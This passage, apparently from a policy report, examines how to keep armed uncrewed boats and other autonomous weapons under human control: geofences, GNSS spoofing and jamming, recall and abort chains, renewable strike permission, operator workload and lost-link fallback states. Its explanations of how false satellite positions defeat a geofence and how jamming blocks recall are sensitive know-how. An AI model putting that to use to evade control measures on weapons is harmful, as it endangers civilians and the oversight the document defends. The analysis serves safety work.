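Yu and Scheidegger tested their geofence in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 655 scenarios with two cars, an electric Audi and a petrol Lincoln. In 243 of the scenarios, the car would have left the permitted area without help. The software predicted the car's path 0.3 seconds ahead, changed the steering or braking as little as possible, and braked fully if it found no workable correction.

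Their main score has a maximum of 1 and falls when the software misses a coming breach, intervenes needlessly, or intervenes and fails to keep the car inside. The best versions scored 0.935 for the Audi and 0.922 for the Lincoln, and they intervened in 6.6% and 5.0% of the cases that needed no intervention. These versions used small neural networks to correct a physical model of the car. The better of two purely physical models scored 0.896 and 0.905, so most of the performance came from the physics. Steering mattered more than the neural networks' correction, since no version scored above 0.81 in a comparison of versions that could only brake.

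These scores don't measure how likely an armed boat is to stay inside its fence. The cars' positions were always known exactly and the fences were fixed, and Yu and Scheidegger left position errors and tests on a real vehicle to future work. A boat at 35 knots travels only about 5 metres in 0.3 seconds, so it needs a much longer prediction, during which waves and current add errors that a road doesn't. A boat also lacks the cars' emergency fallback, full braking. It can still use the same structure of predicting, correcting as little as possible, and having a fallback ready.

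### How wide the buffer has to be

The simplest protection is to make the boat turn back well before the line. The necessary buffer is:

buffer = speed × delay + distance to turn + position error

Suppose a boat is heading straight for the boundary at 18 metres per second. The sensors, software and rudder together take 3 seconds to respond, during which it covers 54 metres. It needs another 60 metres to turn, and its position may be wrong by 10 metres. The buffer has to be 54 + 60 + 10 = 124 metres.

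That is a modest sacrifice for safety in a permitted area several kilometres across. The 10-metre allowance is reasonable for a working satellite receiver but far too small for one receiving false signals.

If the receiver places the boat 5 kilometres further inside the fence than it really is, the software will turn the boat back when it appears to be 124 metres from the line but is really 4,876 metres outside. The code works as designed, so testing it with correct positions would never reveal the problem. The barrier function doesn't help either, because it uses the same false value of h.

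Allowing for a 5-kilometre error would require a buffer of 5,114 metres on every side, which would leave no usable water in a permitted area 10 kilometres wide.

A false signal could also send the boat somewhere much worse than just outside the permitted area. In *The Legality of Electromagnetic Interference with Maritime Autonomous Vehicles*, Reynolds and Nasu (2025) point out that a state could use such a signal to divert an uncrewed vessel that endangers shipping to another destination, such as a port. A port would be an especially dangerous destination for a vessel carrying a live warhead.

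### How often satellite navigation fails at sea

Position errors of several kilometres are common in some seas. Ships' AIS broadcasts include the positions their satellite receivers calculate, so researchers can infer interference when many ships appear to jump at once. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) applied this method to more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. It found 31 areas of persistent interference worldwide, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. The median episode lasted 40 minutes.

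The Black Sea was the worst affected. Between 902 and 2,297 vessels there reported impossible movements, depending on how strictly the researchers counted. These reports were concentrated around Sevastopol, Sochi and Novorossiysk. Some ships seemed to sail in circles for days, while others seemed to jump hundreds of kilometres. A year later, *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) still found clusters of false positions at Sevastopol and Novorossiysk.

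In the Baltic, Winkel and colleagues saw the AIS positions of ships near St Petersburg jump about 50 kilometres north or south, and sometimes about 10. They could not tell from AIS alone how large the affected areas were, because gaps in the data may mean only that no receiver was in range. *Shipborne Observations near the Kaliningrad Border* (2025), by GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University, gives better evidence, from measuring equipment aboard a ship. The researchers found combined spoofing and jamming from several transmitters in different places. Their earlier study from shore had recorded mostly jamming, according to Inside GNSS.

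Satellite navigation in the Baltic was no more reliable in 2026. Poland's telecommunications institute recorded major GNSS disruption along the north coast on 63% of days in August (Parsonson, *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country’s North Coast*, 2026). A station on the Danish island of Bornholm had logged 30 cases of GPS disruption by late summer, against 16 in all of 2025 (Dagens PS, *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön*, 2026). One cargo ship sailing between Gdańsk and Gotland had no reliable GPS for 24 hours. Its autopilot stopped working, so the crew steered by hand with a magnetic compass, a fallback that an uncrewed boat does not have.

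The source of jamming can also move. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that an analyst suggested a ship with its tracker switched off had caused the wave over Stockholm, while a Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia. If the analyst is right, planners can't just mark the jammed areas on a chart and route the boat around them.

UKMTO (2025), a British office that collects security reports from merchant ships, said that reports of interference in the Gulf were rising in October 2025, before the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports, using data from the analysis firm Windward, that more than 1,100 ships had faulty positions within a day of the war's start, including positions at airports and at a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List counted 283 ships on the same day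 and 2,694 over the first eight days. The gap between the two firms' counts suggests that they measured different things, so the totals are best treated as rough.

The interference also rose and fell. JMIC (2026), a naval information centre that advises merchant ships, reported that by 3 May it was sporadic and below its March level. An expert told the British parliament that in June it affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz (The National, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, 2026). The Corsair attack on Bandar Abbas, on the same strait, followed in July. CENTCOM did not say how the boats navigated.

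Merchant ships are an imperfect guide to how a weapon would perform under GPS interference. Many of them receive only the oldest civilian GPS signal, according to the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026). Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to fake, although a strong jammer can still drown them out. A well-equipped naval boat would probably accept false positions less often than these figures suggest, but a cheap one with a commercial receiver might do no better than a tanker.

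### What backup navigation can do

An inertial navigation system measures the boat's acceleration and rotation and calculates how far it has moved since its last known position. It can't be jammed or spoofed because it receives no outside signal, but its errors accumulate. If the accelerometer has a constant error b, the position error at first grows as ½bt². With b = 0.001 metres per second squared, the calculated position is off by 1.8 metres after a minute and 180 metres after ten minutes. The error grows more slowly over longer periods. A common rule of thumb for a good aircraft-grade system is about one nautical mile of error per hour, and cheaper systems are far less accurate.

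The buffer has to grow at the same rate. The table adds that rule of thumb to the 124 metres of the earlier example, using interruptions of the lengths that ships have experienced:

| Time without a trustworthy satellite position | Necessary buffer |
|---|---|
| None | 124 m |
| 40 minutes (median episode found by Raymaker and colleagues) | 1.4 km |
| 3 hours (typical early in the Gulf war, according to Hunt) | 5.7 km |
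| 24 hours (the cargo ship in the Baltic) | 45 km |

In a permitted area 10 kilometres wide, even a boat at the exact centre would drift far enough off its estimated position to reach the boundary after a little over two and a half hours. Inertial navigation can therefore cover a short attack run through jamming, but not a patrol lasting weeks. A submerged UUV depends on inertial navigation even in peacetime because satellite signals can't reach it.

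Radar can correct the drift by matching echoes from the coast to a stored chart. The error of a radar fix grows with distance but not with time. At a range of 10 kilometres, a one-degree bearing error shifts the position by about 175 metres. The method fails in open water because it needs a recognisable coast or fixed structure within range, and transmitting can reveal the boat. Radar may also depend partly on satellites. The UT Radionavigation Laboratory notes that GPS synchronises ships' clocks and radar equipment, and Dagens PS reports that Swedish authorities have observed disturbances to radar in the Baltic.

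Depth matching estimates position by comparing echo sounder readings with a map of the seabed. The position error is roughly the depth error divided by the slope of the seabed. If the sounder and the tide table are together wrong by half a metre, the position error is about 50 metres where the bottom falls one metre in every hundred, and about 2.5 kilometres where it falls one metre in five kilometres. Much of the seabed is too flat, or too poorly surveyed, for the method to help.

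None of these methods replaces satellite navigation on its own, but the software can compare them and look for disagreement. It can easily reject a position that would mean the boat had jumped 10 kilometres in a second or sailed across an airport, but small shifts are harder to detect. In their survey of AIS data, Raymaker and colleagues looked for speeds above 60 knots, positions on land and departures of more than 5 kilometres from the predicted track. They acknowledge that they would miss smaller displacements. A boat with an inertial system can apply a tighter test, but it can't reliably detect a false shift smaller than the system's own drift, which is about two kilometres after an hour without a good fix.

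Comparing GPS with another satellite system such as Galileo is a weaker check than it seems, because interference with both at once is another common-cause failure. In October 2025, JMIC (2025) received reports of interference with equipment that used GPS, Galileo and the Russian system GLONASS together. *New Baltic study finds spoofing surge near Kaliningrad*, an online summary of the ship-based Baltic study, describes false GPS signals arriving while the other systems were jammed. The receiver then has a false position that appears valid and no other satellite position to compare it with.

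The last remedy is to treat an uncertain position as a breach. Once the possible position error exceeds the distance to the attack fence, the software treats the boat as outside and disables the attack. This is the only remedy that still works when the others have failed, as long as the software estimates the possible error correctly. It also has a serious military drawback, because an enemy could stop every attack just by jamming. A navy fighting in the Strait of Hormuz would be under strong pressure to relax the rule.

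The rule is still worth keeping for the attack fence, at least where civilian ships are nearby. It helps less with the movement fence, because a boat can't calculate which way leads back inside without a known position.

### Moving ships and changing boundaries

A geofence does not protect a ferry or other civilian vessel that enters the permitted area. In 1988, a Harpoon missile hit a freighter that was inside the exercise area off Kauai, where even a perfect geofence would have allowed the missile to go.

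Software can draw a moving exclusion zone around each known civilian ship, but the zone has to grow as the information ages. A ferry doing 20 knots covers 3.3 nautical miles in ten minutes. If the boat's last report of the ferry is ten minutes old, a half-mile safety circle has to expand to 3.8 miles, and in a busy strait a few such circles could cover the whole channel. The reports often come from AIS, so interference that throws off the boat's own position may also throw off the ferry's reported position. The barrier condition is also harder to satisfy, because a moving zone can overtake a boat that is staying within its limits.

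A warship that was inside the attack fence when the commander approved the attack may enter neutral waters before the boat can hit it. The software therefore has to keep checking the predicted point of impact until the end of the run, and break off the attack if that point moves outside the fence.

An outdated boundary is harder to notice. Authorities may reroute a shipping lane, or a neutral country may let a hospital ship anchor in a spot that was empty the week before. A boat on a 30-day mission may still have the old map. Each fence should therefore expire, as the permission to attack does, unless the boat receives an updated fence.

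In Yu and Scheidegger's design for cars, outside services can propose boundaries, but an on-board safety controller checks every proposal and is the only part allowed to brake or steer. An armed boat needs the same arrangement, with stricter rules about who can change the fence. Enlarging an attack fence amounts to a new order to attack, because it exposes ships that the commander never considered. The commander who set the original limits, or someone with equal authority, should have to approve the change, and a second person should check the coordinates. The software that proposes targets should have no power to move the fence.

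Shrinking a fence usually reduces risk, so an operator on watch should be able to do it alone and at once. But a smaller movement fence can leave the boat outside its permitted area, with a shoal or a tanker between it and the new line. The controller should apply the new limit on attack immediately, but check that the boat has a safe route back into the permitted area before enforcing the new limit on movement.

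## Recall and abort after launch

A geofence can't react to a ceasefire, or to a rescue ship that comes alongside the target ten minutes before impact. Someone has to call the weapon off, and the attack goes ahead if any of five steps fails. A person must notice a reason to stop, a person with authority must decide to stop, the order must go out with proof of who sent it, the weapon must accept the order, and it must still have the time and room to comply.

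### From noticing to complying

People can be very slow at the first two steps. On the night of 21 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy fighters that were returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The jet's crew ejected before the cruiser's missile struck, and a second missile passed just behind the other jet. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew ignored or never heard other calls to stop. A cruiser under attack is more confusing than most control rooms, so five minutes is probably a bad case. In five minutes, an attack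 boat at 35 knots covers 2.9 nautical miles.

The recall order must also come from an authorised controller. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that an uncrewed system accept commands from only one authorised controller at a time, and that it reject and report invalid commands. This prevents unauthorised people from controlling the system, but it can also delay a legitimate recall. If headquarters learns of a ceasefire and the boat accepts commands only from the ship that launched it, headquarters has to contact that ship first.

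For the fourth step, the Department of Defense recommends keeping the abort function separate from the AI software, so that a fault in that software can't block it, and says the abort may need its own command path. It also recommends that "safety significant" commands require at least two independent messages in the right order. This makes sense for firing, where a stray message could kill someone, but less sense for an abort. An abort is also safety significant, but if it required two messages, losing either one would block it, so one authenticated message should be enough.

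A weapon can also receive the wrong command when contact returns. In an accident at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, an MQ-9 drone without a working uplink accelerated and took off by itself. Six seconds later the uplink came back and control passed automatically to the pilot's console. The throttle lever there was still at idle from an earlier landing attempt. The US Air Force found that the drone adopted that setting, stalled and crashed. The console should therefore show the operator which commands it will send before it takes control.

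Finally, the weapon must be able to carry out a recall order. A boat with a range of 1,000 nautical miles can't return to its launch point from a target 600 miles away, so it needs somewhere else to go. The Department of Defense recommends letting the operator set alternative recovery points before or during the mission.

A recall can work well when there is time. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its data link and flew 23 miles towards Washington. A software fault had disabled its programmed response to a lost link. Once the operators regained contact, they ordered it to land, and it did, as Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports. If operators lost contact with an attack boat on its last mile, they would not have time to regain it and recall the boat.

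### The last point at which an abort works

Every attack has a point beyond which a reason to stop comes too late. Its distance from the target is roughly:

last abort distance = speed × (time to decide + time to deliver the order) + distance to turn clear

Suppose a boat is approaching at 18 metres per second (35 knots) when a tug appears beside the target. The operator takes 20 seconds to recognise the tug and decide, the order takes 3 seconds to arrive and pass its checks, and the boat needs 150 metres to swing clear. The last abort distance is 18 × 23 + 150 = 564 metres. If the decision were as slow as the one on the Gettysburg, the distance would be about 5.6 kilometres, and a small camera may not show a tug that far away.

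An unmanned strike boat can disarm its warhead in less distance than it needs to turn away, but it may still ram whatever is ahead. In 2016, a missile hit a Taiwanese fishing boat and killed the captain without exploding.

The same delay matters far more for a fast weapon. The speeds below are illustrative:

| Weapon | Assumed speed | Distance covered in 30 seconds | How an abort reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
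| Submerged UUV | 5 knots | 77 m | Sound, or radio when it surfaces |
| Attack boat | 35 knots | 540 m | Radio or satellite |
| Wire-guided torpedo | 50 knots | 770 m | The wire, while it is intact |
| Subsonic missile | 500 knots | 7.7 km | Radio or satellite, if it has a link |
| Supersonic missile | 1,300 knots | 20 km | Radio or satellite, if it has a link |

Whether a missile can be recalled after launch depends mainly on whether it has a data link. Recent versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile have a two-way satellite link, which lets an operator redirect them in flight. The Harpoons of the 1980s had no link, so the one that hit the freighter off Kauai could not be aborted after launch. A missile that homes on reflected laser light can be diverted without a link if the person aiming the laser moves the spot onto empty water while the missile still has enough height and speed to follow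 it.

A wire-guided torpedo's link is the hardest to jam. But the wire can snap, and a submarine that has to manoeuvre hard or leave quickly may need to cut it. The torpedo then continues the attack using its own sonar, unless its designers programmed it to stop.

A submerged UUV moves slowly enough to leave plenty of time for a decision, but a recall or abort order may not reach it. If it surfaces for messages every six hours, an order sent at a random moment waits three hours on average, while the vehicle travels 15 nautical miles at 5 knots. An acoustic message can arrive sooner because sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, but only if a transmitter is already within a few kilometres. A UUV's last abort point is therefore usually its last scheduled contact before the attack.

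### What a recall is worth

A rough calculation shows how quickly small weaknesses add up. Assume a 90% chance that someone decides in time, a 70% chance that the link is then working, and a 98% chance that the weapon carries out an order it receives. These figures are invented. Each one is conditional on the steps before it, so they can be multiplied:

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.98 ≈ 0.62

The recall fails nearly four times in ten, although two of its three parts work at least 90% of the time. Perfect execution would raise the success rate only to 63%, and perfect decisions to 69%, but a link that worked 90% of the time would raise it to 79%.

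The obvious remedy is to send the order again. That works well if messages get lost at random, because each attempt is then a fresh 70% chance. It works badly against a jammer that blocks the link throughout the approach. Suppose there is a 25% chance of such continuous jamming, and that otherwise each message has a 93.3% chance of arriving. A single message still gets through 70% of the time, but repetition now adds very little:

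| Times the order is sent | Recall succeeds, random losses | Recall succeeds, possible continuous jamming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 80% | 66% |
| 3 | 86% | 66% |
| 10 | 88% | 66% |

A second communication link that fails for different reasons would do more to get an abort order through than repeating the order on the first link. The Corsair shown in 2025 let its user switch between two satellite links, which helps if one network fails but helps less if a single jammer near the target can drown out both receivers.

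Even 70% may be too high near the target, where defenders have the most reason to jam the link and where the boat's camera first shows who is there. The link can work for 99% of the voyage and still be down for the last two minutes.

### The drone that hit USS Chancellorsville

On 16 November 2013 a BQM-74 target drone struck the American cruiser Chancellorsville off Point Mugu, California, during a test of the ship's new combat system. The BQM-74 is a 13-foot jet-powered drone that imitates an anti-ship missile. The drone was remotely controlled, so the accident provides little evidence about autonomous targeting, but it tested nearly every step of an abort.

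In the crash described in NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*, the control team ashore launched a drone straight at the ship, as planned, and later ordered it to turn away, but it did not respond. The Navy's investigators found that the control system was misconfigured, which flooded its network with messages and made it unstable. The system also shared a crowded radio frequency band. The controllers had seen it malfunction several times that day, but they went ahead without telling the ship's crew.

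Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a blog post that quotes the investigation at length, also explains that in earlier exercises the ship's display had shown drones still coming in after they had turned away. A sailor who saw this drone closing therefore had some reason to think it had already turned. The crew didn't follow the ship's weapon system's recommendation to fire. According to a passage of the investigation that a reader quoted under the post, many in the fleet believed that shooting down such a drone within 2 nautical miles would spray the ship with fragments.

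The crew had very little time to work this out. At its top sea-level speed of 515 knots, the drone could cover one nautical mile every 7 seconds, so if the crew had waited to be sure until it was 2 miles away, they would have had about 14 seconds. The drone hit at 13:14:00, and the test conductor called "Rogue Drone" 17 seconds later, at 13:14:17. To give the crew even 17 seconds of warning, the conductor would have had to make that call 34 seconds earlier, when a drone at top speed would have been 2.4 miles away.

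The drone punched a 3-foot hole in the cruiser's hull and set the computer room on fire. Navy Times' *Cruiser sailors awarded for heroism after drone strike* (2015) reports that two sailors suffered burns and the damage came to more than $30 million. In 1983, a target drone killed a civilian aboard the frigate Antrim.

Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, blamed "false confidence in the system" for the slow reactions on both sides. Almost everyone involved had thought a collision extremely unlikely. This is a serious problem for any abort that relies on people, because operators come to expect that a weapon will work correctly when it nearly always does. The malfunctions earlier in the day were the best warning anyone had, and they came when cancelling the launch would have had almost no downside.

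The Chancellorsville's crew could also have shot the drone down without relying on its controllers, which a ferry's crew could not do.

### False orders

A weapon that can be recalled remotely may also respond to a false recall signal. In March 1999 a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone worth $45 million, was destroyed in a crash in California after receiving a termination signal not intended for it. The signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The aviation journalist Guy Norris reported that another team was testing its own equipment more than 250 km away, and that the drone was high enough to pick up the signal. After the Air Force's investigation, FlightGlobal reported that the two test ranges had no duty to coordinate their frequencies from day to day. The Department of Defense now suggests giving each vehicle a unique identifier, which addresses this kind of mistake.

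An identifier does not stop a mistaken order from an authorised person. During a missile-defence test in June 2017, a sailor handling the data link marked the incoming target as friendly, and the American interceptor destroyed itself, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017).

An enemy could also try to forge a recall. Strong authentication makes this difficult, but it sometimes rejects a real order. The Department of Defense suggests giving safety-critical commands an expiry time, which stops an old order from taking effect later. But a boat whose clock has drifted might reject a genuine abort as expired.

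How strictly a boat should check a recall or abort order depends on what the order does. An order to hold fire and wait can have the lightest checks, because a false one makes the attacker miss an opportunity. A false recall that sends an armed boat to a new position could endanger a port, and a false self-destruct order could kill anyone nearby, so these orders should have stricter checks.

### Recalling a nuclear torpedo

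The balance between keeping control of a weapon and protecting it from hacking is hardest to strike when the weapon is nuclear. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that uncrewed nuclear delivery platforms could be hacked or go out of control, causing an escalation no government intended. The ability to recall a long-range nuclear torpedo, such as Russia's Poseidon, would reduce the danger of losing control of it but increase the danger of hacking.

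The argument for making a nuclear-armed torpedo recallable is that it takes so long to reach its target. A torpedo that had to cross 5,000 nautical miles at 50 knots would take 100 hours, so a government that launched it because of a false warning would have about four days to discover the error and stop it. No other way of delivering a nuclear warhead between continents leaves as much time to reverse the decision. A ballistic missile reaches another continent in about half an hour, and nobody can recall it.

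A recall order has to reach a torpedo deep in the ocean. Very low-frequency radio penetrates only the top few tens of metres of seawater, so the torpedo would have to come up at intervals or trail an antenna, and either method could fail. The government might never learn whether the order had arrived. Leaders who trust the recall option might also launch sooner than they otherwise would, in which case a failed recall would be worse than having no recall option.

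An attacker could also send forged commands to the receiver. A forged recall would disarm a country in the middle of a crisis, and a forged change of target would be far worse. Horowitz and colleagues expect that the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate will accept the riskiest forms of autonomy. A recall function would be most valuable in these states' weapons, but they are likely to leave it out. They have the strongest reason to do so, since they built the weapons so that an enemy couldn't stop them.

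### Permission that runs out

All the arrangements so far let the weapon continue unless someone stops it. The alternative is a weapon that stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission. Losing the signal then ends the attack, even when the cause is a jammer that would have blocked a recall.

Suppose that a navy launches 1,000 attacks and that 50 of them should stop because circumstances change. On the earlier figures, if the weapons continue by default, the recall fails in 38% of those 50 cases and 19 wrong attacks go ahead. If the weapons need one renewal shortly before the attack, the number falls to about 4, because a wrong attack then happens only when the link works and the operator misses the problem, or when the weapon fails to stop as designed.

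The other 950 attacks were sound. The link fails in 30% of them, and with renewal about 279 stop needlessly. The navy loses roughly 19 sound attacks for each wrong one it prevents. A commander under fire might reject that trade-off, while the owner of a ferry line might readily accept it.

The Department of Defense leans towards requiring permission to be renewed. It recommends that a system enter a safe state when it unexpectedly loses communication for a set time. The main decision is how long that time should be. With a ten-minute limit, a boat at 35 knots can travel 5.8 nautical miles on its last permission, which may be enough to finish an attack that its operator would have stopped. A one-minute limit would end many attacks because of ordinary satellite dropouts.

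How long permission to strike should last probably depends on the target. It should expire quickly for a moving ship in mixed traffic, where the facts can change in minutes. A longer permission is easier to defend for a fixed military pier that someone has just observed, because fewer things can change. In both cases the boat needs a safe way to stop, and choosing one is part of its lost-link behaviour.

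### How many weapons one person can supervise

Renewal also adds to the operator's workload. If one operator supervises eight boats and each needs a fresh permission every two minutes, a request arrives every 15 seconds on average. Nobody can study a camera image, compare it with the chart and consider the law of war every 15 seconds all day, so the operator will soon press "renew" out of habit.

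Robotics researchers use a simple formula for the upper limit:

number of vehicles = 1 + (time a vehicle can run unattended ÷ time each check takes)

One operator can supervise up to six boats in open water if each can run for ten minutes between two-minute checks. A boat on its final approach can't safely run unattended, so the limit falls to one. If the three Corsairs at Bandar Abbas arrived close together, supervising them properly would have required three people, or one person watching a target that someone else had already cleared. CENTCOM has not said how many operators there were.

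In experiments, one person has supervised more missiles or robots at once, but the tasks were easier. In 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported on naval personnel who redirected simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight. One operator could handle 12 missiles, but performance fell with 16. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues studied a 2021 field trial in which one person supervised a swarm of more than 100 ground and aerial robots. The supervisor's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time.

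That result is impressive for moving robots around a mock town but much less reassuring for aborts. A three-minute overload is longer than the 103 seconds an attack boat takes to cover its last nautical mile, and overload is most likely when several vehicles run into trouble together. The trial measured whether one person could keep a swarm on its mission, which is a different skill from spotting the one vehicle in a hundred that should stop.

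The Department of Defense sets no maximum number of vehicles per operator. It recommends minimizing the operator's tasks, prioritizing the critical ones, and designing systems to detect when the operator's performance is slipping. A navy could easily add a firmer rule by staggering the attacks so that no operator ever has two boats inside the last abort distance at once. The second boat would lose the advantage of surprise, however, because the first would already have alerted the harbour.

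## What the weapon does when contact is lost

Nobody can give new instructions to a boat that has lost contact, so its designers and the mission's planners have to choose its behaviour before launch. They must decide how long communication can be interrupted before contact counts as lost, and what the boat does after that.

### How software detects a lost link

The control station sends the boat a short message at regular intervals, perhaps once a second, even when the operator has no orders to give. Engineers call this message a heartbeat. Software on the boat restarts a timer whenever a valid heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches a preset limit, the software treats contact as lost and starts the lost-link behaviour.

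A very short limit causes false alarms. Suppose one heartbeat in ten goes missing at random. With a limit of three missed heartbeats in a row, the software will wrongly declare contact lost about three times an hour. With a limit of five, that happens about once every 31 hours, and a boat at 35 knots travels only 90 metres during the wait. A limit of a few seconds would therefore be enough if heartbeats really did go missing at random.

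Losses of contact at sea tend to come in clusters, because a wave covers the antenna or a whole network fails. Reuters' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* describes a global failure of the satellite network in August 2025 that left two dozen US Navy drone boats bobbing off California for almost an hour. In April 2025, according to Reuters, a Navy safety report had found that Starlink performed poorly when operators controlled many vehicles at once. The August outage would have counted as lost contact under a five-second limit but not under a one-hour limit, and a boat at 35 knots can cover 35 nautical miles in an hour.

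People disagree about how much a short dropout matters. A Pentagon tester counted a five-hour flight by a Fire Scout helicopter as incomplete if the data link dropped out for five minutes. Rear Admiral Bill Shannon rejected that standard (Breaking Defense, 2011). His objection is reasonable for surveillance, where five minutes is less than 2% of a five-hour flight, but an attack boat could make its whole final approach in that time.

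One solution is to set several time limits, so that the software suspends the attack after five seconds without contact and begins a longer response, such as returning, after several minutes. A drop in signal quality can give an earlier warning. *AUSLUN* (2026), a design in which an aerial drone guides a boat by camera, applies both tests to visual tracking. Its software treats the vessel as lost when no valid detection arrives within a time limit or when confidence in the detection falls too low. It then searches around the last known direction and resumes its task when it finds the vessel again.

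An armed boat should resume less readily, since one heartbeat getting through jamming doesn't mean the link has recovered. The Department of Defense recommends treating a system that has been out of contact as unsafe until someone verifies its state. Its guide gives the example of an aerial drone that receives an order to fire just before the link fails. When contact returns, the drone and its weapons should default to the planned state. On a cautious reading, the drone should hold fire until the operator repeats the order.

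Silence may be planned. If a UUV surfaces every six hours to communicate, five hours without a message is normal, but a missed check-in is a warning sign. The software therefore needs the communication schedule as well as a timer.

Links can also fail in only one direction. If the boat can receive but not send, the operator can still abort the attack but can't see the target. If it can send but not receive, the operator may clearly see a tug in the way but be unable to stop the boat.

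### The possible responses

| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to an approved target | A reliable position, a way to recognise the target, and a current approval | Circumstances change and nobody can stop the attack |
| Wait in a set area | Fuel, a reliable position and open water | Fuel runs out, or other vessels enter the area |
| Return | Fuel, a reliable position, a clear route and a safe place to arrive | The boat goes to the wrong place, or brings a live warhead home |
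| Stop | A working engine cut-off | The boat drifts and obstructs other vessels |
| Sink | Deep water and a dependable way to flood the hull | The boat stays afloat, or leaves explosives on a shallow seabed |
| Make the warhead safe | A mechanism that works without the link or the main software | The mechanism fails unnoticed, or the hull still rams something |

A boat that loses contact can make its warhead safe alongside any other response except an attack. This removes the worst danger from a boat that waits or returns.

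Responses also differ in whether the operator can undo them. After the Starlink outage, a boat that had waited could have resumed its mission, while one that had sunk itself would have been lost to a network fault. It makes sense to start with a reversible response and use irreversible ones only if the loss of contact continues. The Department of Defense suggests that alternative recovery points along the route can also serve as "fail-safe zones" for recovery or disposal.

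Even a planned response can be wrong for some faults. In another of the department's examples, an uncrewed sea craft's steering cable snapped, and its preset safe state left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch, but that would not have helped if the link had failed too. *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Greek fishermen found a Ukrainian-designed attack boat circling with its engine running, though nobody has established why.

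Civilian shipping now has a more systematic approach. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) for autonomous cargo ships. The code requires a predefined "fallback state" for a ship that can no longer operate within its limits. Designers must assess the risks of this state and be able to test it, and a ship may need several independent fallback states. The code is voluntary and excludes warships, but attack boats would also benefit from having several. If jamming blocks both the link and satellite navigation, a boat that can only respond by returning may have no safe response left.

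### Stopping leaves the boat adrift

A vehicle that stops when it loses contact can cause an accident. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) points out that a remotely driven car that brakes after losing its connection may be hit from behind. A boat that stops can also be hit. During a US Navy test in 2025, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it, David Jeans reported for Reuters.

A stopped boat also moves with the water:

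drift distance = speed of current × time

A boat that stops when it loses contact drifts 12 nautical miles in 12 hours in a steady one-knot current. That is the full width of most countries' territorial waters, so a boat that stops just outside a neutral state's waters could wash ashore there half a day later. If wind pushes the hull another 0.6 knots in the same direction, it drifts about 19 nautical miles. A tidal current carries the boat less far because it reverses roughly every six hours. If the current peaks at one knot, the boat drifts about 4 nautical miles before the tide turns, which is still far enough to reach a ferry route.

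The boat also becomes harder to find as it drifts. If searchers' estimate of the drift is off by up to half a knot in an unknown direction, after 12 hours the boat could be anywhere in a circle of 113 square nautical miles. An anchor would prevent the drift, but only in shallow water. The boat could use its engine to stay in place, but that takes fuel and a reliable position fix.

The Department of Defense's guide defines a safe state in two ways. The main text defines it as a state with an acceptable level of risk for the circumstances, and the glossary defines it as one in which the system can do no harm to people or other entities. A stopped boat with a live warhead might meet the first definition in empty ocean, but it can't meet the second anywhere. The stricter definition is better for a boat that may drift for hours, because nobody can be sure the water around it will stay empty.

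### Returning to the wrong place, or with a live warhead

Returning seems safer because the boat goes back to people who can deal with it, but this depends on accurate navigation. If jamming has also blocked satellite navigation, the boat may have to rely on its compass and estimated speed. A heading error of five degrees over 200 nautical miles would put it about 17 nautical miles to one side, perhaps outside a different port. Spoofing could also lead it to the wrong port.

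A boat that loses contact and navigates home correctly brings a live warhead to its own harbour. The Department of Defense lists unsafe returns to base among the hazards of uncrewed systems, and warns that weapons may come back unused and possibly armed. The boat should therefore stop in a waiting area outside the harbour, away from traffic, until someone has checked the warhead. If a network failure sends two dozen boats home at once, they also need separate places to wait.

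### Harbour, transit and final approach

In harbour, the boat should usually stop within seconds, because its handlers are nearby, another boat can tow it before it drifts far, and its warhead should not yet be armed. But if another vessel is bearing down on it, it may need to move out of the way first. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes software that examines a camera image after an alert and picks one short path from a set of checked options. The boat would follow that path only until a person takes over, so this method could cover only a brief loss of contact.

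A boat that loses contact during transit has more time to wait than one on its final approach. It can slow down in a planned area for several minutes, then head for a fail-safe zone if contact doesn't return. On the final approach, the default should be to suspend the attack and turn towards open water.

If the time limit is long, that default can take effect too late. At 18 metres per second, a boat with a 60-second limit travels 1,080 metres before it responds, and it may need another 150 metres to turn clear. If the link fails within the last 1,230 metres, the boat still reaches the target. A five-second limit reduces that distance to 240 metres. The limit should therefore shorten as the boat approaches the target.

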